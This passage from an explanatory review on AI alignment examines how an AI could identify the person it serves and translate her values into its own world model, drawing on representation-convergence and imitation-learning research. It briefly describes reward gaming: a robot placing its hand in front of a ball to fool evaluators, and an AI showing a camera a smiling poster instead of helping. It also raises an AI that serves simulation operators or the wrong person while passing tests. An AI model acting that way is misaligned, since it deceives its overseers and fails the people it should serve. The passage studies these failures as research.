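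A more serious worry is that the AI might consider it likely that it is inside a simulation. The simulation's operators could have chosen not to run it, so they would be precursors, and the AI might serve them instead of Ana. Kosoy first proposed a classifier to reject such hypotheses, but had no concrete plan for building one. She later argued that it might not be needed. A simulation that matches everything the AI observes has to include Ana responding to the AI as quickly as she does in reality, so the AI would still identify her as the user. This argument depends on a theorem that Kosoy has conjectured but not proved. It could also fail if the simulation's copy of Ana were too crude to count as an agent.

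PreDCA is the most complete proposal here for identifying the person, but it applies to an AI whose beliefs already have the required mathematical form. A neural network trained to predict video doesn't provide a list of programs and physical facts. Kosoy thinks researchers will have to either work out what deep learning guarantees and modify the method, or find a different learning algorithm with the guarantees they need.

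### Goals that refer to someone else's model

Even if the AI has found Ana and knows exactly what she is trying to achieve, her goal is still expressed in terms of her own picture of the world. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes the difficulty this creates. An AI shows someone pictures from two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but none of the pictures shows it. The person ranks the two worlds about equally, although they would much prefer the one without the genocide. They value a latent variable in their model of the world, and the pictures are only evidence about it.

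A latent variable in Ana's model may have no counterpart in the AI's. If she visits a grave so that her grandmother's spirit will be at peace, an AI whose model contains no spirits has no variable that corresponds to the spirit. She may also care about facts she has never worked out or can't determine from her observations, such as whether a clean-looking cup has germs on it. Asking her to rate outcomes won't help in these cases, because her ratings depend on what she believes about the outcomes.

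Some readers objected that this is a different problem from building a training signal that points to a concept the AI is known to have. The reply was that finding a counterpart is only one part of the pointers problem. Even if the AI has a good concept of a clean cup, somebody still has to connect its goal to that concept. A follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, separates several issues because readers had taken different ones to be the main point.

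The natural latents described earlier guarantee a translation for concepts like temperature, which can be inferred from many separate parts of the world, but not for a spirit. The right translation of "spirit" may depend on Ana. If she stopped believing in spirits, she might decide that looking after the grave was what mattered all along, or she might stop going. A rule that matched her model to the AI's by structure alone couldn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

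### Her ontology or the AI's

An AI that learns a person's values from behaviour could express them in its own ontology or in the person's. Standard IRL in effect uses the AI's, because it assumes that the person plans with the same model of the world as the AI. Suppose Ana puts milk into a fridge that the AI knows is broken. If the AI assumes she knows this too, it would naturally conclude that she wants sour milk. It could instead treat her action as a mistake, but to predict which mistakes she will make, it needs to know what she believes about the fridge, so it still has to model her ontology.

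In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of ignoring such differences. Their example is Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she thinks all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows that the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

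Their method infers her reward R and her simplified picture of the task, T̃, together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃),

where ζ is the path she took. They also give a limit on how much the observer can lose by using the true rules of the task, T, in place of hers. The loss is at most

γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² × (the largest difference between T and T̃).

A difference of 0.1 means only that Alice assigns 5% of the probability to the wrong outcomes in some situation. With γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, it allows a loss of up to 9, out of a maximum total discounted reward of 10.

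In the simulations, Alice walked through three mazes in which some blocks had passages that she might not notice. When she didn't notice them, she reached her preferred goal in only one maze. Ordinary IRL inferred with high confidence that she preferred the other goal, while the joint method identified her preference correctly. When she knew about the passages, the two methods did about equally well. Rane and colleagues also asked 100 people to judge the same paths, and their answers were much closer to the joint method's than to ordinary IRL's.

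This is good evidence that an observer needs to model what a person believes. But it is an easy test of translation between ontologies, because Alice and the observer described the maze with the same squares and differed only about which ones she could cross. The researchers also identified Alice for the program and gave it the two pictures of the maze she might have.

If the AI learns Ana's ontology and her utility function in it, it could plan using her model of the world. It would then be better than she is at searching for plans, but no better at predicting their results. If a plan used technology that her model doesn't cover, the AI would ignore most of its effects. The alternative is to translate her utility function into the AI's ontology, perhaps with a map like de Blanc's, and plan there.

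The translation would then have to be reliable almost everywhere. Suppose one future in a million is terrible but translates into something Ana would love. An AI that picked futures at random would hardly ever choose it, but an AI that searches for the highest score will look for exactly such cases. Concepts like autonomy are especially risky because they matter a great deal to people but may do little to improve predictions, so the AI's model may not contain a good match.

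### Translating without knowing the translation

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, found conditions under which nobody has to write down the translation. They assume that a person describes each course of events ξ by a list of feature strengths, λ(ξ), and values it by adding these up with a fixed weight for each feature. The AI has its own list, λ̂(ξ), which might be the activations inside a large neural network. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that turns the AI's list into the person's:

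Ψ λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every ξ.

For example, suppose the AI describes a kitchen by two numbers, a and b. Ana's idea of "tidy" is a + b, and her idea of "safe" is a − b. If she gives tidiness a weight of 3 and safety a weight of 1, she values the kitchen at 3(a + b) + (a − b) = 4a + 2b. The AI can learn this formula without knowing her concepts or how she weights them, as long as some translation into a and b exists. If she rates a kitchen with a = 1 and b = 0 at 4, and one with a = 0 and b = 1 at 2, the AI can learn the weights 4 and 2 directly. It can then correctly value a kitchen with a = 2 and b = 1 at 10.

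People also rate what they believe happened, and their beliefs may be wrong. In an experiment that Lang and Forré cite, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought the hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Their approval taught the robot to put its hand there. To avoid this, the AI needs a second list, ε̂(o), to represent what the person believes after seeing an observation o. The same matrix must translate this list into the person's actual beliefs. The AI can then attribute the approval to grasping the ball.

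With both lists, the ratings determine the person's values if the beliefs behind them cover every combination of features that can occur. In Lang and Forré's example, a person rating computer code misses a security hole, so their ratings are compatible with a reward that favours security holes. Adding one program in which the person notices a hole removes the ambiguity, even though they still miss the first one.

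In practice, they propose using a large model's activations for λ̂. In support, they cite sparse autoencoders, which use a linear transformation much like Ψ to map a network's activations to features that people can interpret. They call constructing ε̂ the most speculative part. It could involve either instructing the same model to think like a typical human evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of it.

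The instruction might change the model's answers without changing its internal features. Lang and Forré note that a network's activations sometimes show that a statement is false even when the network outputs that it is true. As evidence on the other side, they cite a model trained to predict people's behaviour whose activations also predicted human brain activity. Neither finding shows that a model's features can reproduce a particular person's mistakes. The theory also requires the translation to be exact, and Lang and Forré leave an approximate version to future work.

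This approach makes the pointers problem more manageable because the AI doesn't have to find Ana in its world model. It treats whoever supplies the ratings as Ana. If Ben rates a few kitchens on her tablet while she is out, the AI will learn his preferences as hers.

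## Two arguments about what robot imitation shows

An AI that learns from ratings on a tablet doesn't have to find Ana in its world model, as long as she is the one holding the tablet. Robots that learn from video get similar help, because somebody has aimed the camera at the demonstrator or strapped it to the demonstrator's head. There is an argument that the robots' success is still a good sign for an AI that has to find a person without such help, and another that it has no bearing on that problem.

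### The argument from success

The hopeful argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Robots learn skills from video of people.
2. The link between a human body and a robot's can arise from broad training, without anyone writing down a map.
3. Finding a person in a learned world model is also a matter of linking two representations, the one in which people describe Ana and the one in which the AI predicts her.
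4. Broad enough training should therefore solve that problem too.

Kareer and colleagues hold the first two premises. They call transfer from human video an emergent property of varied robot training, though they also manually specified which points on a human hand correspond to the end of a robot arm. They write about robots, not about finding people in world models, so the third premise and the conclusion are a reconstruction of what an optimist could add.

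The closest published claim to the third premise is about text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective arrive at a common structure. A program could then learn to translate between two of them without matched examples. If the same were true of an AI's world model and another model that people already understand, people could find Ana in the model they understand and translate from it into the AI's.

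### Do separately trained models become alike?

Jha and colleagues' conjecture is a stronger version of the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The original hypothesis is that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text.

Two networks can be compared by which items each places closest to a given item, even though their embeddings of that item aren't directly comparable. For one photograph in a captioned collection, a vision network gives the ten closest photographs, and a language model gives the ten captions closest to its caption. If three of those captions belong to photographs in the first list, the overlap is 0.3.

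Huh and colleagues measured this on 1,024 items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with larger collections. The overlap between vision and language networks fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of networks that both handled images, or both handled text, kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 as the collection grew. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only a few other cars near it, so both networks pick those. In a large one, the vision network finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions that name the same model of car.

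The overlap between images and text did stay stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text doesn't fully explain the difference.

This evidence suggests that very different models will have something like the category "person", because it is broad. Image and text models agree least on distinctions within a category, such as telling Ana from Ben. Two models that both learn from video might agree more, since networks for the same kind of data agree on much finer detail.

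Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, raise a different objection, which is that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. To correct for this, they shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the photographs, compute the score again many times, and find a threshold τ that chance rarely exceeds. A score *s* with a maximum of 1 then becomes

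max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

With a threshold of 0.25, for example, a raw score of 0.30 shrinks to about 0.07. CKA measures how similarly two networks arrange a whole set of items. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision networks from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85.

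Gröger and colleagues think this refines the hypothesis rather than refutes it, because networks still converge on which items are neighbours, though not on how far apart they are. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is already about 1% of the collection, so the remaining agreement is coarse. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats these as competing hypotheses and proposes that what two networks share depends on how each was trained and for what purpose.

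Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. The random-weight models had not been trained on anything, so their similarity must have another source, probably their shared architecture.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on world models. The researchers trained world models for five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze or moving a rope. Each model received its images through a different ready-made vision network, and a second network, the predictor, learned to forecast the next image's features. At the start of training, the predictors' neighbourhoods usually matched less well than those of the vision networks. Over ten rounds, the predictors'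 neighbourhoods often became more alike. Li, Ma and colleagues also spliced part of one predictor into another with a small trained adapter, and several of the combined models still planned nearly as well.

One model, which used an older type of vision network called a ResNet, didn't converge with the others. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to its architecture. But it was also the weakest planner on four of the five tasks, so it may have been a worse model overall. The predictors all had the same design and learned the same tasks, which should make convergence easier. None of the tasks involved a person.

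### Translating between models without matched examples

Similarity helps the argument from success only if a program can use it to match the items in one model to those in the other. Suppose one text model gives cooking and baking a similarity of 0.8, baking and football 0.2, and cooking and football 0.1. A second model has three unlabelled clusters, A, B and C, with similarities of 0.2 for A and B, 0.8 for B and C, and 0.1 for A and C. The only assignment that fits is A as football, B as baking and C as cooking. If football were equally similar to cooking and baking, those two could swap places, as the doors did in the two-door room.

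Jha and colleagues' program, vec2vec, learns to translate embeddings between two text models from a million texts for each model, with no text in common. It uses discriminator networks and cycle consistency, as some methods for matching bodies do, and also trains the translators to preserve the similarities between texts. In tests on pairs drawn from five text models, the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 to the translated one in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair.

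The results were less reliable outside these conditions. On medical records, accuracy fell to 1% for some pairs. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 72% when translating to or from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. Training was also unstable, and for two unrelated text models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) removed most of the instability with a method much like the three-topic example. The method groups each model's embeddings into about 20 clusters, matches the clusters by their similarities to each other, repeats this 30 times, and then refines a single linear map. It reached at least 96% accuracy on all the same pairs, in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. But both models' texts came from one collection of questions, so they covered the same topics in the same proportions. An AI's world model and a person's description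 of a kitchen would probably not match as closely.

Images and text are a harder test. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025), a program named clusters of images by comparing distances alone. Its best accuracy was 51.1%, where guessing gives 10%. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, aligned separate collections of photographs and captions. Their score is the share of captions that rank ahead of the right one, which is 0 for a perfect map and 0.5 for chance. They describe the alignment as coarse, with an average score of 0.154, compared with 0.0006 for CLIP, which had learned from 400 million matched pairs.

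*From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by using several models at once. All the vision networks process the same photographs, so the correspondence between their embeddings is known, and the same is true of the text models. The method combines the vision embeddings into one space and the text embeddings into another, then searches for a single map between the two. Matching models one pair at a time had failed in 68 of 105 cases, with failure defined as more than 5% of captions ranking ahead of the right one. The combined method never failed, and its average score was 0.0099.

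However, the combined method scored 0.51 on medical scans and 0.52 on molecules, no better than chance. So separately trained models sometimes share enough structure for a program to link them without matched examples, but this depends on the subject and on how similar the two collections are. Nobody has shown that it works for individual people in a world model.

A translation is also useful only if someone already understands one of the two models. Vec2vec can reveal the contents of stolen embeddings because it translates them into a model the attacker owns. To find Ana by translation, someone would need a second model in which they could already identify her, perhaps one trained on photographs with names. The third premise is therefore only partly right, because linking the models could transfer Ana's label only after someone had attached it in one of them.

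### The argument from presupposition

The sceptical argument begins with this dependence on people:

1. Every working method for learning from human video gets the demonstrator's identity from cameras, labels or trackers that people supplied.
2. The harder problem is to find that identity.
3. Success at a task is no evidence about a part of it that somebody else did.
4. Success with robots therefore shows nothing about the harder problem.

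Nikulin and colleagues argue for a narrower version of the first premise, that latent action learning needs supervision when there are distractors. They found that providing true actions for 2.5% of the data made a large difference. The word "every" in the premise is a generalisation from the systems described so far. DreamX comes closest to an exception because its codes followed hands without labels, but hands did most of the moving in its footage. A co-author of *finding goals in the world model* lends support to the second premise, having come to see identifying agents in the model, or even just computations, as "the key difficulty" in carrying out the proposal. The last two steps of the argument are a reconstruction.

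The third premise seems right. A robot that is given a box around the demonstrator has not shown that it could find the demonstrator without one. But the conclusion follows only if the AI in the harder problem must also work without a box, and it's not obvious that it must. Its developers would have the same cameras, labels and trackers. If a few labelled examples are enough for a robot, perhaps they are enough for a world model, and developers may never need to solve the problem of finding a person without labels.

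### Pointing to Ana with examples

A reader of *finding goals in the world model*, which assumes a tool that lists the agents in an AI's world model, made a similar suggestion. The reader proposed talking to the operator or playing footage of the operator, then seeing which of the listed agents becomes active.

Suppose the tool lists 1,000 items, and someone plays 20 clips, half of which show Ana. An unrelated item that switches on and off at random has about a one-in-a-million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of matching her presence in every clip. Even with 1,000 such items, a single false match is very unlikely. Twenty clips would be plenty if everything except Ana varied at random.

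In practice, some other things will vary with her. If she wears a green coat in all ten clips, the item for the coat also passes the test, and so does an item for whoever is cooking, if nobody else cooks. Another thousand clips like these wouldn't rule out either item, but one clip of Ben cooking in the green coat would rule out both. As with the mat in the two-door room, the examples have to distinguish between the remaining possibilities.

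The experiments with images and text support the use of examples. When Yin and colleagues fitted a map to matched pairs of medical scans and captions, the score improved from 0.51 to 0.15, and for molecules it improved from 0.52 to 0.056. Both fits used all the training pairs rather than a handful. When Schnaus and colleagues added 100 or fewer pairs to their unpaired method, it substantially outperformed other methods that use pairs.

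Examples can also remain useful after the model changes. The reader wondered whether the proposers feared that an AI might stop representing its operator as an agent at all, and pointed out that a formal search for agents would then fail too. Footage of Ana would still be usable if the cameras hadn't changed, because someone could play it to the new model and look again.

This reply shows that "nothing" in the sceptic's conclusion is too strong, because robot experiments do provide evidence about how many labels a learner needs and what goes wrong without them. That evidence would help anyone who planned to point out a person to an AI. But the clips only help to choose among the items on the list. If the tool returns an item that recognises Ana's face and none that represents her decisions, more footage won't reveal what she wants.

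### Mirrors, mannequins and remote control

Ordinary footage of Ana at the counter fits several rules for identifying the person to serve. The AI might learn "human shape", "human shape that moves" or "whatever is choosing these movements". All three rules pick out Ana in a normal kitchen, but they give different answers in less familiar cases.

| In front of the camera | For copying a movement | For finding someone to serve |
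|---|---|---|
| Ana's reflection in a mirror | Usable, with left and right reversed | Ana, who is not where the image appears to be |
| A mannequin | Nothing to copy | Nobody |
| A generated video of a person | Usable if the movement is possible | Nobody in the video |
| A robot that Ana operates remotely | Usable, and already in robot form | Ana, who is out of view |
| Ana wearing a pattern that hides her from a detector | Usable if the system can still find her | Ana |

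A mirror image causes little trouble for a robot that only needs to see how a cup gets onto a rack. But an assistant that mistakes the reflection for a second person might put a second cup of tea behind the mirror. Counting only moving figures as people doesn't solve this, because the reflection moves exactly as Ana does. That rule excludes the mannequin, but also Ana when she is asleep in a chair.

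Robots already learn from generated video, as in the stair-climbing tests by Cao and colleagues. Generated video is fine for imitation as long as the movement is physically possible. But an assistant that inferred a generated person's goals and tried to satisfy them would not be serving a real person, although whoever asked for the video presumably had goals of their own.

Remote control is even more common. Much of the robot data behind current VLAs shows an arm that a person off camera was operating. A policy trained on this data learns which movements follow from which images, and doesn't need to represent the operator. The operator matters for the harder problem, because only the operator has goals, and a learner that had associated goals with human shapes would look for them in the wrong place. Kareer and colleagues treat a human as one more kind of robot body, which works well for transferring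 skills but removes this distinction between operator and robot.

Researchers have designed printed patterns, known as adversarial patches, that stop a particular detector from finding whoever wears or holds one, even though people can easily see that person in the same picture. The detector has evidently learned features that go with people in its training images and that a piece of printed card can disrupt. This doesn't mean that a large world model would fail in the same way, but it shows that good performance on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of good performance on unusual ones.

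Developers should probably label examples of all five cases. That would settle how the AI treats mirrors and mannequins, but not cases that nobody had thought of. Suppose Ana gives the remote-controlled robot a list of chores and disconnects, and the robot continues by itself. Is the assistant still watching Ana's actions? Footage labelled "Ana" and "not Ana" wouldn't settle this unless somebody had already decided whether the robot's actions count as hers.

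*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures in two models are not enough to establish what the models represent, and relates this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If part of a model becomes active for both people and mannequins, it might represent people and be mistaken about mannequins, or it might correctly represent "person or mannequin". Two models could be alike in every measurable way and both represent "person or mannequin", so their similarity wouldn't show that either one represents people.

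### Learning the tracker instead of the person

When labels come from software, the AI may learn what the software marks instead of what the developers meant. Suppose a tracker labels 10,000 frames and wrongly marks Ana's reflection as a person in 200 of them. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours a model that has learned "whatever the tracker marks", which matches all 10,000 labels, over one that has learned "person", which matches only 9,800.

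More data from the same tracker doesn't help, because a million frames would contain about 20,000 of these errors, all biased in the same way. Random errors would do less damage. If the tracker had failed on 200 random frames, no simple rule would predict which ones, and "person" would fit the labels about as well as any other rule the model could learn.

Something similar may have happened to Xiang and colleagues' robot, which got worse with more tracked video. Human labels can have the same flaw, as when evaluators misjudged whether a simulated hand was holding a ball.

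The difference matters more once the AI can act. If its goal is for Ana to be happy and it identifies her by the tracker's output, it could satisfy the goal by putting a poster of Ana smiling in front of the camera, which is much easier than making her dinner. De Blanc's agent had the same option with its thermometer. A robot that only copies recorded movements has no such incentive, because it isn't searching for ways to change the tracker's output. We therefore can't tell from successful imitation whether the AI has learned the person or the tracker.

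### How a wrong reference comes to light

Anyone watching a robot drop a cup can see that it has failed, and even the walker that ran backwards was easy for a person to spot. But this kind of checking requires knowing the task. Kareer and colleagues could sort their robot's failures into fumbled grasps and misplaced objects because they knew where the objects belonged. Someone who didn't know that the eggs were meant to be sorted by colour would have thought the robot was packing them correctly.

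An AI that serves Ben when it should serve Ana may look successful for a long time. If Ana and Ben want the same thing in 95% of situations, a test of 20 randomly chosen situations has a 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% chance of containing no disagreement. With 60 situations, the chance falls to about 5%. A single situation in which Ana wants tea and Ben wants coffee would expose the error, but to choose it, the tester has to suspect that the AI might be serving Ben. If the AI serves whatever the tracker marks, the situation that would reveal this might never come up in testing.

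The score that a program optimises does not reliably reveal the mistake. Yin and colleagues looked at 17 cases in which matching one pair of models had given a map close to chance. Their combined method gave a better map in each case, but the better map had the higher fitting score in only 2 of the 17. On medical scans and molecules, the useless maps even scored higher than maps fitted with true pairs. A longer search would not have helped, because the search was already finding maps that scored well.

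They also tried a check that doesn't use true pairs. It tests whether maps between other models match the same images to the same texts. Given one failed map and one good one, this check ranked the good one higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the fitting score. It also flagged the failures on scans and molecules. Choosing a cutoff between good and bad maps was harder. A cutoff chosen using true pairs on one collection of photographs wrongly rejected 13 of 20 good maps on another.

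The same check might work for Ana. Developers could train several world models separately, use footage to locate her in each, and see whether the models pick out the same person in new footage. That would catch a model that identified Ana by the green coat when the others didn't. But if all the models had learned from one tracker's labels, they might well all identify the reflection as Ana.
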